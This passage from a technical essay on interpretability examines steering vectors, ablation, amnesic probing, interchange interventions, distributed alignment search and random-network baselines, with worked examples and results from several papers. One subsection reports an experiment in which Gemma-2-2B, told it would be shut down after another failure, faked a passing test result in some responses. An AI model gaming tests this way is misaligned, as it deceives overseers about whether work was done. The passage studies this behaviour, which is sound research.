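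They then steered the last layer with a vector equal to the average activation for a mean of 700 minus the average for a mean of 300. Adding enough of this vector to raise the predicted mean from 300 to 500 also made the distribution much wider, while moving along the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. A dose-response plot of the mean alone would not have shown this difference.

Nothing in the task forces the mean onto a curve. Apart from a term that is the same for every x, the log-probability of x under a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

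μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²)

With σ fixed, this changes linearly with μ. A model could therefore store the mean along one direction at the last layer, and steering with half the vector would then give a mean of 500 with the same width. In Llama the width increases, so Llama does not store the mean this way.

The unsteered model's predictions also widened when the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to 700, and they took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight edit may have produced something like this state of uncertainty instead of a confident estimate that the mean is 500.

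Other graded variables do seem to lie along a straight line. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied verb bias in Llama models, which is a verb's tendency to appear in structures like "gave a book to her" rather than "gave her a book", on a scale from 0 to 1. They built steering vectors from prompts that repeated one of 22 verbs in one of the two structures. From layer 15 onwards, adding such a vector at the verb of a new sentence made the model favour the structure used in the prompts.

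To edit the bias in a vector, they reduced it to 50 standardised coordinates, z, and fitted

g(b) = β₀ + β·z

where b is the bias and g stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The smallest edit that changes the fitted bias from b to a target b* is

Δz = [g(b*) − g(b)] β / |β|²

So the method predicts how large each edit should be.

With unedited vectors, verbs that prefer "to" pushed the model further towards "to" than other verbs did. Replacing every bias b with 1 − b reversed this relation, and giving every verb the same bias removed it. A fixed push towards one structure would not have changed the differences between verbs. So these vectors encode a graded quantity along the direction, and later layers respond to how large it is.

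The experiment is weaker evidence about normal runs. Example sentences in a prompt influence a model more when their structure is unexpected, so a "to" sentence has less effect if its verb already prefers "to". The steering vectors showed the opposite pattern. Zhou and colleagues also found an editable signal for how unexpected the structure was, but adding the unedited vectors did not reproduce the normal effect of unexpectedness. Their method fits a straight direction, so it may miss variables stored on a curve.

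### Straight directions that overlap

The cylindrical representation hypothesis explains uneven steering without assuming that concepts lie along curves. Gao and colleagues, who proposed it, assume that concepts are straight directions but that unrelated concepts can overlap. For each prompt, they define an axis from the current activation to one that expresses the target concept. A steering vector built from many prompts rarely points exactly along this axis. Its perpendicular part mixes in other concepts and can help or hinder the target, depending on its direction. Gao and colleagues call the helpful ranges of direction "sensitive sectors."

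They argue that the axis does not reveal where these sectors are. Suppose that formality has the direction (1, 0), humour (0, 1) and politeness (0.6, 0.8). An axis of (0.6, 0.8) could then represent a change in politeness alone or in a mixture of formality and humour. The axis is therefore ambiguous, but steering is not inherently unpredictable. Later layers receive only activations, so the model must respond identically to two prompts whose activations are identical throughout. Any difference in response must come from something the axis leaves out, such as the activations before steering.

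Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B. When they shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vectors, it took more steering strength to make the target concept appear and to make the text incoherent. The perpendicular part therefore contributes to the effect. But shrinking it also shortens the whole vector, so both changes would require more strength under almost any theory.

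They also compared pairs of prompts steered with the same vector. Prompts with similar axes were no more likely to need similar steering strengths for the concept to appear (correlation −0.034). The hypothesis predicts this, but noise in the language model that judged the texts could also produce it. If the variable lay along a simple curve, prompts with similar starting points and targets should respond alike, so the result is also mild evidence against curvature as a general explanation of uneven steering.

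### Equal steps with unequal effects

Suppose a researcher builds a difference-of-means vector for Monday against the other six days. In the circle example, this vector points from the centre through Monday. Adding enough of it turns any day into Monday, and subtracting it makes Monday less likely. The researcher would be right that the model distinguishes Monday and that later layers use the difference. But the days lie on a circle, not on a line with Monday at one end, so subtracting a large amount of the vector from a Monday activation moves it to the opposite side of the circle, halfway between Thursday and Friday.

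To detect the curve, a researcher can add the same small vector to activations that start at different values. If the variable is straight and later layers read it linearly, the value should change by the same amount each time. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a vector tangent to the circle at one day has a smaller effect at days further away, and eventually the opposite effect. The steps between neighbouring days also change direction. The cosine between the Monday-to-Tuesday step and the Tuesday-to-Wednesday step is 0.62, and the cosine between the Monday-to-Tuesday step and the Thursday-to-Friday step is −0.90. On a straight line, all these cosines would be 1.

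Unequal effects alone do not prove that the variable is curved. If g in the verb-bias method is the log-odds, raising the bias from 0.89 to 0.99 takes a step six times as long as raising it from 0.50 to 0.60, even though both steps follow the same straight direction. Saturation can also make effects unequal, but it does not reverse them.

A more direct test replaces the fixed vector with the local step along the curve, γ(z + α) − γ(z). If this step has the same effect from every starting value, the variable is real and continuous but curved. At layer 2 of Llama, steps of less than a day along the weekday curve still had unequal effects, so the evidence there favours seven separate states over a continuous variable.

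## Does removing a direction show that the model needs it?

Ablating a direction erases the differences between inputs along it, whereas subtracting a steering vector leaves them intact. So of the two, only ablation tests whether a model needs those differences.

The film reviews from the first section show the difference. The direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), the steering vector is v = 5u, and the average reading over the four reviews is 3.7.

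| Edit | Friendly review (4, 5) | New text (2, 1) | Hostile review (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Subtract v | 1.4 | −3.0 | −3.6 |
| Ablate: h − (u·h)u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to the mean: h − (u·h)u + 3.7u | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Suppose the model labels a text friendly when the reading is above 3. Ablating the reading to zero makes the model label every text hostile, while setting it to the mean makes the model label every text friendly. Each edit gives all texts the same label, so accuracy on a balanced set of reviews falls to 50%. A researcher who counted only the friendly labels would draw opposite conclusions from the two edits.

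Zero is also outside the reviews' natural range. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such edits on one scale. For two matched inputs with opposite values, replacing the reading of one of them with c is a dose of

λ = 2(m − c)/Δ

where m is the midpoint of the two readings and Δ is the other input's reading minus this one's. A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 is neutral, and −1 gives the input its partner's value. For the friendly and hostile reviews in the table, m is 3.9 and Δ is −5, so ablating the friendly review to zero is a dose of −1.56. This makes it more hostile than the hostile review. Using the mean gives −0.08, which is nearly neutral, but the mean is not always safe. In their experiments, doses from mean ablation reached a size of 5.1 on pairs whose readings differed little.

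Some experiments mix removal with reversal. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested whether a small model chose the wrong name because of a direction from which one can read whether a name had appeared before. Removing half, one, two and four times the direction lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 29.7%, 29.0%, 27.0% and 23.0%, respectively. If the direction caused the errors, accuracy should have risen. If "one" means the whole component, only the 29.0% result tests removal. Removing twice the component reverses the sign of every reading, and removing four times the component reverses the sign and triples the size.

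### What removal can rule out

If a model needs a variable for a task, it should do worse when the variable stops varying. To first order, setting the reading to its mean μ changes an output score by

(μ − u·h)(g·u)

where g is the gradient. The change is zero if the output does not respond to the direction, and also if the reading never varies. Ablation can therefore reject a dormant direction that steering would rank first. The table shows this for the three-unit network, whose hidden units are (x, 0, x) and whose output is 2h₂ + h₃.

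| Direction ablated | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (x, 0, x) | x |
| h₁ | (0, 0, x) | x |
| h₂ | (x, 0, x) | x |
| h₃ | (x, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (x/2, −x/2, x) | 0 |

The last row is a false positive. Ablating the mixed direction pushes the dormant unit to −x/2, which cancels the real signal. Ablating h₁ and h₂ together exposes the error because the output stays at x. Makelov and colleagues exposed a similar error by patching the whole component.

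If the gradient is the same for all inputs, the changes caused by ablation average to zero, because the differences between the readings and their mean cancel out. Ablating a used variable should therefore make the behaviour depend less on the input, but may not make it rarer, so experiments should measure how much the behaviour depends on the input.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this argument in *Amnesic Probing* using BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's final activations, removed the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), until probes did no better than guessing the most common answer. They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations. As a control,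 they removed the same number of random directions.

In the setting below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was about 94% before any edit. All figures are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
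| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well (guessing would score about 59%), but removing them didn't lower BERT's accuracy. When the word was hidden, removing them lowered accuracy by about one point. BERT may still use phrase boundaries earlier in the network, since removing them from some middle layers reduced its accuracy on hidden words.

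Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.085) between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing that property hurt performance. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a property can be readable at a given place without mattering there.

When the word was hidden, removing information about its broad part of speech lowered the model's accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences inspected, the model predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". A model that lacked information about which kind of word belonged there should make such mistakes.

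### When removal takes too much

INLP had removed hundreds of directions from activations with 768 entries, so the damage might have had little to do with grammar. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests and compared INLP with mean projection. Mean projection removes only one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean activation and the mean of the others. The table gives word accuracy in percent.

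| Property | INLP | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. Mean projection did more damage than its control in every case, even though it removed at most 45 directions, and probes performed close to chance afterwards. The results still support the conclusion that BERT uses grammar at this point, but the effect is much smaller than the original experiment suggested. Removing grammatical relations lowers performance by about 15 points instead of 87.

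Comparing an ablation with ablations of random directions doesn't rule out that it damaged something correlated with the property. In the earlier analogy example, ablating the difference of means would also disrupt the unit for "Imagine", the only one that later layers use. Performance would fall much more than it would from ablating random directions, even though the model never used the analogy unit.

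Elazar and colleagues addressed this by giving BERT the true value of the removed property and retraining its output step. Accuracy recovered for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. Recovery shows that the value can make up for the loss. It is weak evidence about the original model, though, because retraining can teach the output step to use the value in a new way. Supplying the values without removing anything raised accuracy by 3–4 points.

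### When removal takes too little

A failed ablation may also have left the information in place. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation h = (y, y), which stores the same value twice. If a probe reads only the first entry, ablating its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if the model reads the first entry and doesn't change if it reads the second.

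Jiang concludes that neither result shows whether the model needs y. That is right about the information in y, but the claim that the model uses a particular direction is narrower. If ablating the first entry alone ruins performance, that is evidence that the model uses that entry, even though another copy exists. The leftover copy matters most when ablation has no effect. In this example, ablating the difference of means removes both copies, because the difference is parallel to (1, 1).

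In small models trained on simple sequence tasks, Jiang found that information left behind after an ablation can reverse the conclusion. One task was to track whether a string of zeros and ones had contained an odd number of ones so far. On this task and a related one about combining permutations, ablating one probe direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%. Removing directions until probes failed or the procedure reached a limit lowered performance by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by at most 4%. These removals often took out most of the 128 dimensions. In one run, removing 23 directions left probes at chance but didn't change the model's performance, so that model did not need the information a linear probe could read there.

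The method of removal matters in larger models as well. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested how well probes could tell correct from incorrect answers. In Llama-3B, removing one direction chosen to erase the signal lowered the probe's AUC from 0.94 to 0.48, about chance, while 32 rounds of INLP lowered it only to 0.73. The direction was therefore necessary for the probe, but the test did not measure whether the model's own answers got worse.

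Even a complete removal may be hard to interpret. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) tested edits to BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. Removing this information scored 0.33 out of 1 for completeness, while switching it with the same classifiers scored 1.00. Removal counted as complete only if a separate probe, trained only on real sentences, gave singular and plural equal probability. Canby and colleagues point out that replacing "boy" with "boys" switches a noun's number, but that English has no equivalent way to remove it.

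### When the rest of the model compensates

Later layers can also restore what an ablation removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed the broad part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes at later layers lost only 6–13 points. Similarly, *LEACE* (2023) used a gentler method of removal and found little effect on BERT's predictions until layer 8. The effect was largest at layer 11, although probes read part of speech best in earlier layers.

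*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported similar compensation between components. After researchers knocked out one attention layer, another had a larger effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the name task in GPT-2 and removed the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output. The model's preference for that name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 in log-odds, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the preference by a further 0.57, so the main heads mattered about three times as much as the first ablation suggested.

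Gong and colleagues call these backups dormant, although they already contributed something before the removal. Ahmad and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require components to switch on. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried over half of the effect behind true-or-false verdicts. They then weakened and reversed those neurons' signal in steps and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict. Within the natural range, the contribution followed

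contribution = a + γλ

where λ is the dose defined above, and a and γ are constants for the component (with a separate a for true and false statements). Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative. Such a component contributes more as the main signal weakens, so what looks like repair is a constant dependence that ablation reveals. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 behaved the same way. However, the larger models had only one task, and the researchers had chosen components whose outputs favoured or suppressed words about truth. Components that really switch on may exist elsewhere.

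Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads across several model families and found that the rest of the model usually compensated only partly, by an amount that varied greatly between tokens. Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from normalisation, since removing a head's output tends to shorten the activation, and rescaling then amplifies what remains. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a direction is unused, unless the researcher also checks for leftover information and compensation by later components.

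### Steering cheating in Gemma

A small 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B seems to show that a model can respond to steering without needing the direction. An independent researcher told the model that it had failed a coding test seven times and would be shut down if it failed again. The model could try to solve the problem or set a variable that faked a pass. Another language model judged 50 responses per condition. Gemma cheated in 26% of responses without steering, 44% when the researcher added a vector for calm and confidence, and 4% when the researcher subtracted it.

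With 50 responses each, the 95% confidence intervals are about 18 ± 18 points for the rise and 22 ± 13 for the fall, so the fall is clear but the rise is borderline. In a second scenario, where Gemma could copy a stored answer, cheating fell from 46% to 8% when the researcher added the same vector and to 0% when they subtracted it.

The researcher also trained probes to predict cheating from activations during the responses, then subtracted the probes' directions as the model wrote new responses. When the direction trained most directly on cheating was subtracted, one judge's ratings showed cheating changing by −10, +3 and +7 points in three conditions, an average of zero. A second judge's ratings showed changes of 0, −30 and +2, an average of −9. Each condition had 30 to 50 responses, so the margin of error is about ±20–25 points for each change and roughly ±13 for the average. These results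 rule out a large, consistent reduction but not one of ten points.

The judges' ratings were also inconsistent. For unsteered responses in the first scenario, one judge put the rate of cheating before suppression at 80% and the other at 33%, compared with 26% in the steering experiment.

The researcher attributes the contrast to the kind of edit, saying that adding a vector works but suppressing a probe's direction doesn't. However, the two experiments also used different directions at different layers. In another scenario, subtracting a third vector, built from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions, lowered cheating from 65% to 20%, so subtraction can work with a suitable direction.

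The experiment also did not test whether Gemma needs the emotion direction, because the researcher never removed it. Testing this would mean setting the activation along that direction to its mean and checking whether cheating still varied between prompts as before. Comparing the overall cheating rate before and after would not be enough, because removing a variable the model uses can raise that rate, lower it or leave it the same.

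## Is swapping in a natural value a better test than adding a vector?

Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a direction, but not how later layers treat different values along it. Swapping tests this by replacing a variable's value with the one it has on another input and checking whether the output changes to match. Shih and colleagues did this for a sign that their model had to track. Causal abstraction extends the idea to any variable that a researcher can include in a hypothesis.

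### Matching a network to a small causal model

The researcher first writes down a causal model, a short list of variables with a rule for computing each one. An alignment then assigns each variable to a part of the network, such as a direction in the activations at one layer. The researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source, and makes the same swap in the causal model and the network. In the causal model, the researcher sets one variable to its value on the source input and runs the rest of the model on the base input. In the network, the researcher runs the base input and replaces the matching part of the activation with its value from the source run.

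Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the causal model's prediction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats an accuracy of 100% as an exact match between the network and the causal model, and anything lower as an approximate match. In practice, a test covers only a sample of the possible swaps.

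Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a tiny network that computes "p and q". With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both true. The causal model stores p and q separately and then combines them.

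Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ stores p. The base input has p false and q true, with activation (−0.34, 0.94), and the source has both true, with activation (0.60, 1.28). Switching p to true in the causal model changes its answer to "true". Copying the source's h₁ into the base run gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, so the network still answers "false" and the guess is wrong. The network stores p along the direction u = (0.94, 0.34) instead. Patching along u gives (0.60, 1.28), the natural activation for two true inputs, and the network's answer becomes "true".

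The four possible inputs make 16 base-source pairs. The table compares swapping with steering at a strength of 2, which is twice the natural difference along u.

| Edit | Along u | Along h₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 units | "True" for all four inputs | "True" for all four inputs |
| Subtract 2 units | "False" for all four inputs | "False" for all four inputs |
| Swap between inputs | Right on 16 of 16 pairs | Right on 15 of 16 pairs |

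Even along u, adding 2 units makes the network answer "true" when q is false, which setting p to true should never do. Swapping in a natural value avoids this error because the inputs determine the size of the edit. Steering also seems to give perfect two-way control along either direction, whereas swapping shows that h₁ is the wrong place for p, though on only one pair. An edit that did nothing would be right on 12 of the 16 pairs, because the correct answer changes on only four. High accuracy therefore means little without the accuracy on pairs where the causal model predicts a change.

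### How distributed alignment search finds the direction

In a real model, nobody can find u by inspection. DAS learns it as follows:

1. Choose a causal model, one of its variables, a place in the network and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Start from a random rotation of the activation space.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both activations. Replace the first k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, rotate the result back and let the network finish.
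4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the output the causal model predicts becomes more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After training on many pairs, measure the accuracy on new ones.

Grant and colleagues explain that the coordinates belonging to no variable form a subspace for activity irrelevant to the causal model. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) chooses k by repeating the training with different values and keeping the best, while the method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns k along with the rotation.

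Geiger, Wu and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, so the right answer was (w = x) = (y = z). DAS found subspaces for w = x and y = z with 100% accuracy. They then fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it in a single word. DAS again reached 100% accuracy, this time for a variable recording whether one of the differing words entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

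The second result was misleading. The subspace split into two parts that held the identities of the two words. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so the swap works even if the model has not yet computed the relation. The subspaces for w = x and y = z did not split this way. So even a perfect score may not show which variable the subspace holds, and researchers need to test its parts as well.

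### What a swap demands

Every swap along a direction is also a steering edit whose size and sign come from the two inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) accordingly describes patching and steering within one formal theory.

However, a steering study usually predicts only that the behaviour will rise or fall. In a swap test, the causal model predicts a particular output for each pair of inputs, and sometimes predicts no change. A dormant direction fails the swap test unless training mixes it with a direction that varies, as in the dispute over misleading patches.

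### Why can a part of an activation do more than the whole?

Copying the whole activation transfers everything the source run has computed at that place, yet swapping only the value along a single direction trained with DAS often changes the output more. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a simpler explanation for this than supposing that DAS has isolated the variable especially well.

Suppose Δ is the source activation minus the base activation, and g is again the gradient. If we split Δ into perpendicular parts, their first-order effects on the output score add up to g·Δ, the first-order effect of Δ as a whole. So one part can have a larger first-order effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the score in the opposite direction.

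For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), and patch along (3, 1)/√10 or along the perpendicular direction, (−1, 3)/√10.

| What the patch copies | Change in the activation | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| The part along (3, 1)/√10 | (0.9, 0.3) | 1.2 |
| The part along (−1, 3)/√10 | (0.1, −0.3) | −0.2 |

The part along (3, 1)/√10 beats the whole because it moves the second entry by 0.3, although that entry is the same for both inputs. The perpendicular part moves it back. The direction halfway between Δ and g does best, with an effect of 1.207. If the angle between Δ and g is θ, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole, is

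½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This is 1.207 at 45° and about 3.4 at 80°. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the final activation, so a trained direction could have overshot by a large amount.

In one of their cases, Qwen2.5-0.5B is given a film review that ends "This movie is". They measured the log-odds of "terrible" over "great" and called the change from replacing the whole input the total effect, T. Copying the whole final activation must change the log-odds by exactly T, because the model computes its answer from that activation alone. Copying only the activation's component along a single direction trained with DAS changed them by 3.0T. If the log-odds were −2 for the positive review and +2 for the negative one, T would be 4 and the patched run would end at +10, far above the +2 for the negative review itself.

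### Changing only the training objective

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the probability of the predicted answer rises, until that probability is almost 1. Training therefore keeps pushing towards larger effects even after the patch has matched the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with a squared error that penalises departures from T in either direction. They trained with both losses from the same starting directions, in 14 models and on 90 tasks.

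At the final activation, optimizing cross-entropy gave an effect larger than T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect for each model ranged from 1.64T to 3.00T. Optimizing squared error instead, with the same model and data, removed most of the excess and gave effects that differed from T by a median of 3.0%.

The excess on the grammatical tasks remained when new sentence pairs changed only the noun's number. The original pairs often changed the noun too ("senators" against "minister"), which could have added a second feature that works against the variable. That would be a defense of DAS, because a direction that isolates the variable should then do better than the whole activation. The medians were 1.20T to 2.14T with the new pairs, compared with 1.17T to 2.09T with the original ones.

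Interchange intervention accuracy can hide the excess because it records only whether the answer is right. In 317 of the 1,103 cases, both the trained direction and the whole activation gave the right answer on every test pair.

In the middle of a network, copying one activation may not produce T, because the model can also use information from the other tokens. The reference there is therefore the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. In six small models, directions trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than this reference at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. At 4,300 places, copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in its most favourable context, but the trained direction did. That effect was usually small, with a median of 0.04T.

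A direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation even if it wasn't trained. With the name task excluded and effects summed over all places, the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of the whole activation, the average gradient had 0.93 times, and the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. So most of the excess came from combining a direction along which activations vary with one that affects the output.

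### Checking a trained direction against the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for reporting the effect of a trained direction:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place, with a confidence interval. Use its best context, either alone or together with one other region of text at the same layer.
2. Divide the trained direction's effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about the model.
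3. If the whole activation has no clear effect but the trained direction does, do not conclude that the model uses that place.

They also freeze attention at its unpatched values in every case to see how much of the effect depends on redirecting attention. The table shows the check on the film review, with effects expressed as multiples of T.

| Place | Whole activation | Trained direction | Trained direction, attention frozen |
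|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Final activation | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

At "cherished", most of the trained direction's effect came from making the last word attend more to the verb. The effect was also nearly one-way, and in one training run patches towards the positive review changed the score by only 0.03T. Testing each sign separately would therefore have exposed the problem. At the final activation, the excess comes from the angle between g and Δ and does not depend on attention.

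Comparing a direction's effect with that of swapping the whole activation measures the size of the effect, not whether the direction is right. The residual-stream direction that passed the other tests by Makelov and colleagues had a larger effect than the whole activation, while the misleading direction in their three-unit network has exactly the same effect. Swapping the whole activation can also miss an effect that the model spreads over several earlier tokens.

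A similar lesson applies to steering vectors trained to maximise an effect, although the ratios measured for swaps do not carry over. A swap along one direction is never longer than the natural difference Δ, but a steering vector can have any length, so training can push the output even further beyond anything the inputs produce. Suppose that copying the whole activation from a flattering answer into a neutral one raises the log-odds of flattery by 1, and adding a trained vector raises them by 4. The extra 3 is a result of the training and doesn't show how strongly the model normally uses flattery at that place. This would still be true if subtracting the vector lowered the log-odds by 4. Training the vector to match the natural effect of 1, then testing it on new prompts, would be more informative.

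### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

DAS rotates the activation space, so it can find only variables that lie in linear subspaces. The definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction, and a researcher could replace the rotation with any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with unrestricted maps, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task under five assumptions:

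- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because each activation then identifies its input completely. A sufficiently flexible map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, so the map performs the algorithm even if the network does not.

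Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this problem also occurs in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence with the right name. Their causal model had one variable, for the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, swap accuracy reached 100% even in randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect swap accuracy from the start of training. With linear maps, swap accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance did.

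A swap therefore tests both whether the model uses the variable and whether the map has the right form. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think that the model stores the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They say they cannot formally justify taking the linear results as support for linear storage, though they find it tempting. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

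Steering along a single vector relies on the same assumption about linearity. Success with either method can't by itself establish that assumption, but a map limited to swaps along one direction is much less flexible than the nonlinear maps were.

### The reply from computational explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and even allow that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on new inputs, and there is no reason to expect a contrived map to do so.

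They return to the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. One circuit compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Another compares only the first pair, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and passes that answer to the output. The first comparison and the final answer together determine whether the second pair matches. A suitable map can therefore recover both comparisons from the second circuit, although no unit there represents the second comparison on its own.

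The difference matters when the inputs change. Suppose a child who has learned the task with shapes and faces can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child compares each pair separately, we would expect them to succeed with pairs of arrows, because only the objects are new. We would have no reason to expect this if the child had learned to get the answers some other way.

An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. Their nonlinear map failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new inputs can expose a map that has memorised its examples. But it does not expose every problem. On the name task with two names, directions trained with cross-entropy still exceeded the total effect on new sentence templates in all 13 cases that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested.

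Prediction also matters to whether a variable can be wrong. Suppose a network follows the comparison algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. A researcher could add this exception to the causal model and get a perfect match, but then the network's variable would never be wrong. To call the exception a mistake, as Geiger and colleagues point out, we have to prefer the simpler causal model even though it fits slightly less well. Whether the network treats a variable according to its meaning therefore depends partly on which causal model explains and predicts best, and interchange intervention accuracy alone does not determine that.

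### Random networks as a baseline

Another safeguard is to run the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The proposed remedy for interpretability is to apply the whole method, including any training, to B randomised copies of the network. If m of them score at least as high as the real network, the p-value is

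p = (1 + m)/(B + 1)

Twenty copies are enough to reach p = 1/21, or 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests probes in its experiments. In BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than that baseline only in the middle layers. Much of the information was already in the input words, and it survived processing by the randomised copies.

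The same comparison would have exposed the nonlinear maps on the name task, since they worked perfectly on random networks. But a trained network can pass this comparison and still produce an inflated effect because, unlike copying the whole activation, the comparison does not test what a particular place in that network normally passes on. The baseline also has to match the question. Shuffling the labels tests whether the method could have fitted an arbitrary task, while randomising only some layers tests what those layers have learned.

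### What do swapping and steering each prove?

Swapping can distinguish between explanations that ablation cannot. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit alone to zero never changes the output, so each looks unnecessary. But when X is 0, swapping in either unit's value from a run with X = 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that both units affect the output.

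The reverse swap fails because when X is 1, setting A to 0 leaves B at 1, so the output doesn't change. Steering has the same limitation, since raising A from 0 changes the output but lowering it from 1 does not. So the lack of a two-way effect doesn't show that the model ignores a variable.

| Successful experiment | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way steering | Movement along the vector can change the behaviour in both directions | Whether inputs differ along the vector, and whether the model uses those differences |
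| Swapping along one direction | Edits based on natural differences produce the specific outputs that a causal model predicts | Whether the edit works through the model's normal pathway, and whether another causal model fits as well |
| Copying the whole activation | The model passes on a difference between the inputs through that place | Which part of the activation carries it |

Swapping values along one direction is a more demanding test than adding a vector, and for most steering vectors it takes little extra work. Computing a difference of means already requires two groups of texts and gives a direction, so a researcher can swap values along it between the groups without training anything. In the sentiment study by Tigges and colleagues, steering worked smoothly, but swapping reversed the model's answer on few real reviews. This is evidence that one direction carries much less of the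 sentiment in ordinary text than the steering result suggests.

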